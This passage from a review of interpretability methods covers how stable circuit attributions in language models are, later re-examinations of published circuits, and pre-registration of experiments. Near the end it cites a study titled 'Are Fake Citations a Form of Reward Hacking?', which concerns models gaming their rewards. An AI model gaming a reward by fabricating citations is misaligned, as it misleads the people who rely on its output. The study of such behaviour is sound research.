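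These percentages are not the chance that two real analysts would disagree. The threshold rejected 0.3% of the specifications that used the comprehensiveness metric and 78% of those that used the sufficiency metric, so comprehensiveness supplied 52% of the statements instead of the planned quarter. Real analysts might also keep to default settings and agree more often, or differ in ways that the grid leaves out. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues in which the decisions that the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variation between research teams, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

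*ForkSCOPE* also cites critics who say that studies of this type rarely justify treating all their alternatives as equally reasonable. The criticism partly applies here, because each option has a published precedent but a combination that credits a third of the network may not. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale expects that a larger model could raise or lower the flip rate, and had registered a repeat on Pythia-160m but not yet run it.

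### When is a claim stable enough to file?

Mahale proposes a rule that a regulator could apply without deciding which settings are correct.

1. List the choices and every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish a fixed program that turns a circuit into a statement.
3. Run all the combinations and find the share, π*, that gives the commonest statement.
4. Accept the claim at tolerance α if π* is at least 1 − α.
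5. Report how often pairs disagree, how many specifications each option discarded, and whether the result holds within groups such as circuits of equal size.

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of specifications must agree for a claim to pass. The indirect-object claim failed, with 41.1% agreement. Mahale also wrote a version for people affected by a system's decisions. At its coarsest, this version has only two possible statements, and the more common one also failed, with 72.9% agreement.

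The rule is set in advance and gives a definite verdict, but a filer could exploit it. A vague enough statement, such as "the behaviour depends on attention heads", might pass every time. Whoever lists the options can include many that give similar results and omit one that gives a different result. π* also counts only specifications that yield a statement, so a stricter threshold could raise it simply by discarding circuits that lead to other statements. The most common statement in the study came from 3,107 of the 7,561 specifications that yielded one, but from only 20% of the 15,840 that Mahale ran.

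A claim can also pass when many pairs of specifications disagree. If 80% of specifications give one statement and 20% give another, the claim passes at the 20% tolerance, but 32% of pairs disagree. Under Mahale's own plan, anything above 20% of pairs disagreeing counted as unstable. A regulator who wants to apply both standards would need a tolerance of about 11% or less.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

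Disagreement about parts would matter less if the different circuits carried out the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence that they do in a copying task. The model reads a string of unrelated words, sees the first five again and must give the word that followed them the first time. The rule is the same whatever the words are, so the team varied how common the words were. They used three sets of words for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, and searched for a circuit with each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

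In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 37% on average. Circuits from the same band, found with a fresh set of words, overlapped by only 39%, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different routes.

The team then tested what the differing connections do. They started with the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions, then added those found for only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the condition the added connections came from and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. In another test, they copied the model's internal state at the final position from a run on one band into a run on another. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time,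 about as often as when both runs used the same band.

This negative result is convincing only if the tests could have detected a difference. The team therefore trained small transformers that either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules. In all six, the circuits differed, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

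The evidence for a single mechanism is good, though the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but circuits found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The team attributes this to the rarer words' circuits being larger. A second task, in which the model matches a verb to its subject, gave similar results overall but did not show this difference.

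A shared mechanism still does not show which connections deserve credit. Only 21% to 27% of the largest model's connections recurred in all three searches on the same band, so an analyst who ran one search would credit many connections that other working circuits lack. Heads were more consistent. All 25 heads in that model that attend back to the word to be copied belonged to the part shared by every condition. Two analysts might therefore identify the same copying heads but different connections between them.

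### Does a kappa of 0.015 answer the objection?

Mahale recognised that this result could undermine the grid study. If a search merely picks one of many equivalent circuits, changes in the statement show which one it picked and nothing more. Mahale therefore checked whether pairs of circuits were right and wrong on the same sentences. They agreed on 60%, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

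κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Circuits with identical patterns of right and wrong answers score 1, and circuits with unrelated patterns score 0. The result was 0.015, so Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This is not conclusive, because two circuits that work in the same way can still have a low kappa. Suppose each is right on 95% of sentences, and small disturbances from the ablation determine which ones it gets wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the circuits agree on 90.5% of sentences and kappa is 0. Bayat Makou and colleagues report a similar pattern for their own circuits. In all but the smallest model, pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, yet kappa was near zero for pairs from the same band and between 0.15 and 0.27 for pairs from different bands. Mahale's standard would imply that two searches on the same kind of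 words had found different mechanisms, but the transfer tests contradict this.

Mahale's smallest circuits have a different problem. They chose the right name only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing between the two. Circuits that fail at the task will agree little beyond chance, but this is not evidence that the model has several mechanisms for it. The largest circuits were right 95% of the time and all led to the same statement, but that statement covers nearly a third of the network.

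The objection doesn't show that the grid's circuits are sound either. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly used one search method, and its circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Circuits of the same size from a faster method, which ranks connections by gradients, kept only 2% to 15% in the four larger models. Mahale's searches used methods from that faster family. Many of the differences in the grid may therefore be between circuits that perform the task and circuits that don't, and the equivalence found in the copying task doesn't cover those. A fairer test would keep only the grid's circuits that perform the task and check whether the connections that differ between them are interchangeable.

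### Variation from the prompts and the search

Even the copying circuits changed when the team sampled new words. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) traced such variation to the measurements that a search starts from. They ablated each connection in GPT-2 small separately on each prompt, and the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its average. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A search averages these scores and applies a cut-off, so a small change in the prompts can move a connection in or out of the circuit.

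The team measured the consequences in GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They built 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit again with each. The resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. The average overlap was 79% with newly generated prompts and 80% with paraphrases. Oddly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuits more than writing new ones did, possibly because each resampled dataset omits about 37% of the original prompts, so the search uses fewer distinct examples.

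Changing the method had a larger effect. On the later-year task, the team tried seven settings on one Llama model, and six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. They were equally faithful by that measure, so an analyst could not have used it to choose between them. One of the six was the most typical of all seven circuits, and the other five overlapped with it by 9% to 57%. Overlaps were equally low on the indirect-object task, but this is weaker evidence because every circuit there disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

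Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 80% across at least 100 redrawn datasets, a criterion their own average would not meet. *CircuitKIT* includes a similar check but uses three redrawn datasets by default. Three might be enough to reveal a serious problem, but they give only a rough estimate of the overlap. Méloux and colleagues also warn that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally correct, since better measurements might remove some of it.

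Some of the variation is systematic. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object sentence and found that the circuits grouped by sentence format. A search that mixes formats may return a blend of these circuits that depends on the proportion of each format. An analyst could avoid this by registering a separate claim for each format.

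Researchers can also build stability into the search. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run the search many times, each time on a random subset of the prompts. They credit a component if nearly all the runs include it, exclude it if nearly all leave it out, and otherwise give no verdict. If each prompt has a 90% chance of being dropped from a run, and a verdict must hold in more than 95% of runs, their theorem guarantees with high confidence that adding, removing or replacing up to five prompts will not change the verdict. On GPT-2 small, the method removed up to 80% of the connections with no loss of accuracy. The guarantee covers changes to the prompts but not to the metric or the ablation method, which would need separate checks.

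### What a shared standard would have to fix

For two analysts to reach the same verdict, a standard would have to specify at least the following:

- *The behaviour.* This means the prompts, their formats and how many of each, since an average can hide differences between formats.
- *The units.* The final test should ablate the same units that the claim names. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections shared by all conditions in two ways. Keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by between 22 and 85 percentage points.
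- *The ablation.* The replacement values and the altered prompts need fixing together, along with the positions in the text.
- *The search and the score.* A standard should name the search method and give the metric as a formula that includes the order of averaging.
- *The size.* The standard could set the number of connections or a rule for choosing it. It should also require a minimum level of performance, so that analysts do not compare a working circuit with a broken one.
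- *Repetition.* Analysts need to run the search several times and combine the results by a stated rule, such as keeping whatever appears in most runs.
- *The statement.* A fixed program or template should turn the circuit into words.

Analysts who follow the same standard could agree perfectly and still be wrong. When either of two components can do a job alone, a search that deletes harmless parts one by one will delete the first of the two it tests and credit the second. If the standard fixes the order of testing, every analyst would credit the same component, even if it is only a backup for the other.

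Disagreement limits how many analysts can be right. If only one of the nine statements about the indirect-object task can be true, at most 41.1% of Mahale's specifications produced it. A standard that raised agreement to 95% would raise that limit to 95%, but every verdict could still be wrong. To check whether the verdicts are correct, researchers would have to apply the standard to networks with planted circuits, including some with backups, and count how often it leads them to credit the right parts.

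## Published attributions that later researchers re-examined

Another way to judge a criterion is to check whether later tests support the attributions that passed it. Other teams have re-tested several of the best-known ones. Their conclusions aren't final, but they show what the original criteria missed.

### Two accounts of one small network

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Rearrangements that combine in this way form a mathematical group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks with one hidden layer to identify the result of combining two rearrangements, and proposed an algorithm that the networks use.

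The algorithm depends on writing each rearrangement as a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for the combination ab. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, a term unrelated to representational credit.

1. The network turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is ab.

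The team's criterion combined goodness of fit with ablation. In their main network, traces from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Ablating the part of the hidden layer that held ρ(ab) for the larger set raised the loss, a measure of error, from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. Ablating the parts that the algorithm treats as noise did not raise the loss. The team found the same pattern in seven groups and two network designs, with four random starting points each.

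Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the case where the "matrix" is a single number recording whether a rearrangement is even or odd. In their account, most neurons help check facts such as whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5.

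Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place a, and the second moves whatever is in place b to place 5. Together they move object 1 to place 5 only if a and b are the same place. The network gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and a neuron subtracts one place's value from the other's, so the result is zero exactly when the places match. Any other result means that object 1 does not go to place 5. The neuron responds only to positive results, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect negative ones. The 25 facts of the form "object i goes to place j" are enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements. The rearrangements that share one such fact form a coset.

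Stander and colleagues also used ablation. Removing every neuron that lacked the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. The team then made changes to the networks whose effects matched the coset account's predictions. They argued that most of the 2023 evidence fitted the coset account equally well, since a network that counts shared cosets will produce logits that correlate with the traces. Two incompatible accounts had therefore each passed ablation tests on the same kind of network.

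### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. They found that the matrices in the 2023 account shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and that the neurons' weights are built from these vectors. They proved that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when the weights have both the property that Chughtai's team noticed and the coset property.

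This also explained why networks in the 2023 results had learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension. The common one needs at least 5 vectors and one neuron for every pair of them, so at least 25 neurons. The rarer one needs at least 10 vectors, so at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using a stricter criterion. A good explanation should let a program prove how accurate the network is in less time than it takes to try every input.

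1. Use the explanation to build an idealised copy of the network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats all others in the copy.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's outputs could differ from the copy's.
4. Count an input as proved if the margin is greater than that difference.

If the copy scores the right answer higher by 10 and the real outputs can shift that margin by at most 6, the real network must be right too. A vague explanation leaves more of the network unspecified, which makes the worst-case difference larger.

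The team tried this on 100 networks. Testing all 14,400 inputs took 2.2 seconds and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. Using the unified explanation, the team proved an average accuracy of at least 50.4% in 0.75 seconds. This worked very well for about half the networks but proved nothing for the rest, many of which did not fit the explanation when inspected. Using the coset account, the team could prove only 0% for every network. It could not get a useful guarantee from the 2023 account either, because that account did not explain how the neurons multiply.

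A score of 0% does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues point out that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that their own choices may have been too pessimistic. All their networks did show the coset pattern. A stronger objection comes from their repeat of the coset team's interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where totals wrap round to 0 after 52. This group has no cosets of the kind the account requires, because 53 is prime.

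| Change to the network | Accuracy on rearrangements | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make neurons respond to negative totals as they do to positive ones | 100% | 99.88% |

The results follow the same pattern in both columns, so they cannot be good evidence for cosets. Stander's team had considered it especially strong evidence that the last change reduced the loss, but it did so in both kinds of network. The interventions could have ruled out some false accounts, but the team had not tried them on a network for which the coset account was known to be false. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes "approximate cosets" in networks that learn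 modular addition, so a looser version of the coset account might apply to the comparison networks too.

### The older account of modular addition

Chughtai's team had generalised an earlier account, by Nanda and other colleagues, of how a network adds modulo 113. In that account, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. For a chosen frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The hidden layer combines the values for a and b into the cosine and sine for a + b. The logit for each answer c is proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is greatest when c is correct.

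Later researchers kept this outline and worked out how the neurons do the multiplication. Wu and colleagues explain that the neurons only approximate it, and that the approximation multiplies the signal by |cos(πk(a − b)/113)|. For 0 + 56, this factor is 0.014 when the frequency k is 1, so the signal almost disappears, but it is 0.9996 when k is 2. A network that uses several frequencies can therefore get a strong signal from some when others are weak, which helps explain why trained networks use more than one.

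The original evidence for modular addition and the 2023 account of rearrangements left the same step unexplained. Later work on modular addition explained that step without changing the rest of the account, but the step became the main point of dispute over rearrangements.

### A call for auditable interpretability

Lan and colleagues open their call for auditable interpretability with the dispute over rearrangements. They cite the 2023 account, the coset account and the paper by Wu's team that reconciled the two. Both earlier papers had passed peer review and looked credible. A hospital or regulator could not have known which to trust until the later paper appeared.

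They propose three things:

- *Continuous review.* Researchers would use a shared platform to post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms that do not amount to a paper.
- *Guidelines.* The community would turn practices that prove useful on the platform into written protocols, which experts would check. Possible guidelines include running a method on networks where it should fail and reporting unfavourable cases.
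- *Records of dependence.* An auditing system would track the assumptions, experiments and earlier claims on which each claim relies.

The team cites precedents such as the minimum reporting standard for gene-expression experiments and the GRADE system for rating medical evidence. They warn that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour and that the platform would be little use without active participants.

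The guideline about networks that should fail would have helped here, because the modulo-53 test needed no new theory. The records of dependence would help later readers. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* extended the 2023 algorithm as recently as July 2026, and such a record would show that other researchers have disputed the multiplication step. The record would also show the weakness of a retrospective criterion, since someone who credits whatever later research keeps would accept that step because of this paper and reject it because of Stander's.

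But the proposal would not have resolved the dispute on its own. Lan and colleagues describe the two accounts as partly correct but "incomparable" because of their methods. Wu's team did compare them, by proving how the two properties are related and applying a new criterion. A reviewing platform might have prompted somebody to make the comparison sooner, but it would not have supplied the criterion.

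### The indirect-object circuit on new sentences

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small gives the name that appears only once. If that is all it does, it should have no basis for choosing when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues had tested such sentences on the model but not on their circuit. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested them on both, with 200 sentences in each format. The scores are logit differences between the right name and the wrong one.

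| Sentence about John and Mary | Model | Circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| With "Mary was happy" added | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| With "Mary sat on a bench" added as well | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

With the first addition, the model still ranked the right name higher about 89% of the time, so the proposed algorithm cannot be the model's whole method. However, the model's score fell with each repeat of Mary's name, which fits the 2022 evidence that the model detects repeated names.

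The extra names hardly affected the circuit, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The circuit keeps the route from the second "John" to the heads that detect repeats, and the test replaces the routes from every other word with averages. These heads can therefore detect that John's name is repeated but not that Mary's is. This biases the circuit towards the right answer, an advantage the full model doesn't have.

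The credit given to particular heads held up better than the algorithm did. When the team searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads again, with 92% and 85% of the connections overlapping. Other methods gave similar results. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found mostly the same heads but replaced one with a different head from the previous layer. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which used sparse autoencoders instead of whole heads, closely agreed with the original circuit but found small differences depending on which name came first.

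The circuit reproduces few of the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that it scored 0.956 on faithfulness and matched the model's answer on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right. It matched on only 15.2% of the sentences that the model got wrong, usually because it gave the right name.

An average score can easily hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors, because errors are rare. In a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, the model made 225 errors, so a circuit that always gave the right name would have agreed with the model 99.1% of the time. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of the errors. Adding 63 combinations of a head and a position in the text raised this to 75.1% but lowered agreement on the other sentences by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did less well.

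The figure depends on the ablation, as scores for this circuit often do. When Zhang and colleagues used activations from other sentences instead of averages, the original circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to about 91%. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) had reported that the circuit's worst results were far worse than its average even on the original task, and that sentences with a romantic context were a recurring problem.

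### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that such heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Its ablation evidence was strongest for small models made only of attention heads.

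The score in that study measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. Ablating most of the other attention heads raised the score because, according to the paper, damaging ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for in-context learning to get right. A head's effect on this score therefore combines its contribution to in-context learning with its contribution to everything else.

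*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. It concluded from ablations that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. Few heads belonged to both sets, but heads in each set tended to score fairly highly on the measure used to identify the other set. An analyst who ablates the heads with the highest induction scores may therefore also damage the function-vector mechanism and wrongly credit induction heads.

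A comparison with random heads would not reveal the mistake, because random heads would mostly score low as both induction heads and function-vector heads. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), researchers make this kind of comparison by ablating the top 2% of heads in each layer by copying score, and then the same number of heads at random. A more informative control would ablate induction heads but spare any that also score highly as function-vector heads.

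The later study reassigned the credit for learning a task from examples, but the original score was based on predicting ordinary text, for which induction heads may still matter a great deal.

### Facts located in the middle layers

Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, credited MLPs in the middle layers of GPT models with recalling facts, such as which city a landmark is in. They disrupted the words naming the subject and used denoising to find which internal states restored the correct answer. They then changed the fact the model recalled by editing the weights of a middle-layer MLP, which they took as further support.

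Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that causal tracing was almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where causal tracing had not located it. This does not contradict the tracing results, but it weakens the evidence from editing, because a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

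### Taking an attribution to another model

A researcher who credits head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small cannot expect the same head of another model to do the same job. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so their numbers are arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which components of two models might correspond:

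- *Function:* they do the same job.
- *Development:* they appear at a similar point in training.
- *Position:* they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Relations:* they interact with other components in the same way.
- *Configuration:* they occupy a similar region among the possible weights or activations.

Only function is strictly necessary for two components to count as the same, in Trott's view, but agreement on the others adds confidence.

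Trott tested the framework on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. At 16 stages of training, Trott measured how strongly each head attended to the previous token in a set of English stories. In every size of model, such heads typically appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

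Their position was much less consistent. In the smallest models, the heads appeared in layer 3 in some training runs and layer 4 in others. A researcher could therefore predict roughly when another Pythia model would develop such a head but not exactly where. The experiment measured only attention patterns, as Trott acknowledges, so it shows that similar-looking heads recur but not that they contribute to the models' predictions.

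Other attributions have held across models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models. According to Trott, the circuits developed similarly in models of different sizes. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite further examples, including heads that work out the next item in a sequence, which recur across model families, and circuits for grammatical agreement that one model uses for different languages.

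But agreement across models can be falsely reassuring. Chughtai's team found their algorithm in every group and network design they tried, though the matrices varied between training runs. Stander's team found cosets almost as consistently. Repeating a test on more networks does not help if the test cannot distinguish between two explanations in one network. Wu's explanation, which did better under a stricter test, fitted only about half of a set of networks that differed only in their random starting points.

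### Where the original criterion went wrong

For each case, we can ask whether the original criterion, applied as its authors wrote it, would have given the later verdict.

| Attribution | Later verdict | Would the original criterion have given it? |
|---|---|---|
| Angles for modular addition | Upheld, with a missing step supplied | Yes, for the outline |
| Matrix multiplication for rearrangements | Disputed and incomplete | No |
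| Cosets for rearrangements | Correct about neurons but incomplete | No |
| 26 heads for the indirect object | Heads mostly upheld, algorithm narrowed | Yes, if applied to new sentences |
| Induction heads for in-context learning | Reassigned for tasks learned from examples | It measured something else |
| Middle-layer MLPs for facts | Location does not show where to edit | It measured something else |

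The criterion was at fault in the two accounts of rearrangements. Both teams applied their tests competently and both accounts passed, so registering the same tests beforehand would not have changed the results.

The main problem with the indirect-object circuit is that the criterion was not applied widely enough. Wang and colleagues required the difference between the model's score and the circuit's to be small. The difference is 0.37 on the original sentences but 1.95 on the sentences with two additions, which is more than the model's whole score, so the circuit clearly fails on those. In fairness, Wang and colleagues had defined the behaviour by their own templates, and their criterion did not require them to test other sentences.

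Their faithfulness criterion could not have revealed the missing errors, because it compares averages. Their completeness criterion was more informative. The circuit had already failed the hardest completeness tests in 2022, which suggested that the model used components outside the circuit. Zhang's team later identified some of these components and showed what they do.

Later researchers asked different questions about induction heads and factual recall, so it would be unfair to say they simply refuted the original claims. A head can help a model predict ordinary text without being the main reason the model learns from examples, and a layer can carry a fact without being the best place to change it. But the original claims were worded broadly enough for readers to apply them to the new questions. A criterion that named the exact behaviour and intended use would have discouraged this.

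### Why the record does not give a success rate

The proportion of attributions in the table that lasted depends on how they are counted. One of the six succeeded by a strict standard, but all six did if a claim counts when any part of it survived. Treating the two accounts of rearrangements as one case would also change the total.

A larger collection of cases would have the same problem, along with the cherry-picking that Mizrahi found in historians' lists of theories. Researchers tend to re-examine attributions that are famous or easy to reproduce, or that they already doubt. Suppose researchers in a field have published 200 attributions, and other teams have re-tested 20 and overturned 12. The failure rate among those re-tested is 60%, but the rate for the whole field could be anywhere from 6%, if the other 180 are all sound, to 96%, if none of them are.

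As with scientific theories, a proper estimate would need a random sample from a defined list, such as every attribution in the papers that one conference accepted in a given year. Researchers would re-test each claim by the same rule, whether or not anyone had doubted it. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as one attribution and how to treat claims that survive only in part. If the rate was meant to cover other models, they would need a sample of those too. Trott points out that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample, because developers build them for particular scientific or commercial purposes.

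*Position* (2026), which urges researchers to disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, comes closer to this than the cases above. It applies one coding scheme to ten named papers on circuits, causal abstraction, sparse autoencoders, activation patching and probing. It assesses how the papers support and report their claims, but the claims themselves would still need re-testing.

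## Studies that set their criteria before the test

Suppose two analysts each report that ablating a head lowered a model's score from 4.0 to 3.0, a 25% drop. One set a 20% threshold before the test, and the other chose the same threshold afterwards. Since their measurements are identical, it isn't obvious why anyone should trust the first analyst's verdict more.

### Does it matter when someone makes a claim?

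Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating it. *Prediction versus Accommodation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the dispute. Roughly, a theory predicts a result if nobody used the result to build the theory, and accommodates it if somebody did. William Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not much impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes thought the timing was irrelevant, because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason provides the extra support.

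John Worrall holds that only the logical relation between claim and evidence counts. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of each colour. A physicist who calculates the wavelength of sodium light from a pattern of bright and dark fringes can't also cite those fringes as support for the theory, because they were used to set the wavelength. The bright spot in the shadow of a disc does support the theory, because it follows without any adjustment from the idea that light is a wave. It would count just as much if Fresnel had already known about it.

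A threshold is also a number that the analyst has to choose. An analyst who uses some measurements to choose 20% can't cite the same measurements as evidence that 20% is the right threshold. But Wang and colleagues had no such number to choose when they reasoned that repeating both names should cause more errors. On Worrall's view, the errors they found therefore support their account regardless of when they looked for them.

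Patrick Maher's thought experiment suggests that when a prediction is made can matter too. One person watches 99 coin tosses and then forecasts heads for the 100th. Another predicts all 100 results beforehand, including heads for the last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second forecast more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person probably has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. The two forecasts then seem about equally good, because anyone watching can see the pattern.

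Deborah Mayo asks how easily a claim would have passed its test if it were false. Someone who calculates a class's average exam score has built a claim from the data, but it is safe because a wrong average would not fit the scores. By contrast, a study that compares many infant experiences with later personality traits will find some strong correlations by chance, so a researcher who picks those out afterwards has used a test that false claims pass easily.

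Most of these views are compatible with what philosophers call weak predictivism, which holds that a claim made in advance is less likely to have faults such as a poor fit with other knowledge or too close a fit to noise in the data, but that the date of the claim has no value in itself. The date would add little if readers could see every test an analyst had run, but they usually see only those the analyst chose to publish.

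### How later choices can produce a result

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the repeats found effects about half as large. Vaccaro attributes much of the wider failure to replicate findings to flexible choices about which data to exclude, when to stop collecting and what to measure. Researchers can make such choices in good faith and still get a false result.

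An idle attention head can also pass by chance if an analyst tries enough versions of a test. If the head has a 5% chance of passing each version, and the analyst tries ten independent versions, the chance that it passes at least one is about 40%. Real versions overlap, so the true figure would be lower.

Vaccaro demonstrated the problem using anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of language model, prompt, question and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to no effect to the opposite effect. A researcher could report three models that happen to agree and present their agreement as a robustness check.

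The proposal covers behavioural experiments on agents, not studies of their internal components, but most of it would also suit ablation studies. Researchers would register the exact model version, the full prompts, the exclusion rules and the decision rule, and say which analyses are exploratory. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. A plan could include conditional steps, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

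John Horton and colleagues argued that pre-registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that low cost makes it easier to search for a setting that works, so a public commitment matters more. Publishing the code is not enough, because it lets others repeat the final analysis but doesn't reveal the discarded ones.

Researchers could also run the experiment first and register it afterwards, and this objection is harder to answer. Vaccaro relies on disclosure and the risk of being caught. Cheating would be very easy with GPT-2 small, since anyone can download the model and ablate a head in seconds. Researchers could make a registration more convincing by testing on sentences written after they registered. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, uses another safeguard. The researchers trained extra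 networks from three starting points and left them unexamined, to test predictions they had already registered.

### What interpretability studies have frozen

In the August 2026 grid study of the indirect-object task, Mahale froze the thresholds, the program that turns circuits into statements, and the rules for excluding failed runs. Mahale also drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes, so that neither outcome could be written up as a surprise. A log records each later deviation, its date, and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result.

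The disagreement could have resulted from the program using arbitrary boundaries between "sparse", "moderate" and "distributed" circuits. Mahale therefore tried nine other sets of boundaries, and 70% to 77% of pairs still produced different statements.

Mahale had registered the hypothesis that discovered circuits and random sets of connections would be equally stable, but rejected it. Overall, the statements differed in 73% of pairs for the discovered circuits and 68% for the random sets. Mahale did not present this as evidence that searches do worse than chance, because among circuits of equal size, the statements differed more often for the random sets.

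Another hypothesis passed its registered test but still looks doubtful. Mahale predicted that pairs of circuits would disagree in their statements more often than in their answers to individual sentences, by more than 10 percentage points. The overall gap was 33 points. Among circuits of equal size, however, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the circuits disagreed more often in their answers. Registration ensured that Mahale reported the overall figure, even though the comparison was misleading.

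*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how far one direction in activation space lies within a group of others. To count as positive, a result had to exceed the 95th percentile for comparable random directions by at least 0.05. The study's public plan set this margin before any of the measured directions existed. Reblitz-Richardson recorded later changes as dated amendments, each made before the recalculation it allowed.

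Amendments are sometimes necessary because plans have gaps. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which studies models' behaviour rather than their components, registered a rule for interpreting a difference between two conditions. The rule covered a rise of at least five percentage points and a change of less than five, but not a fall of five or more. Evidence that arrived before the main test suggested that such a fall was the most likely outcome. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, the decision tree originally had no rule for a stable reversal. The researchers added one for experiments they had not yet run, but kept the first experiment's verdict under the old rules.

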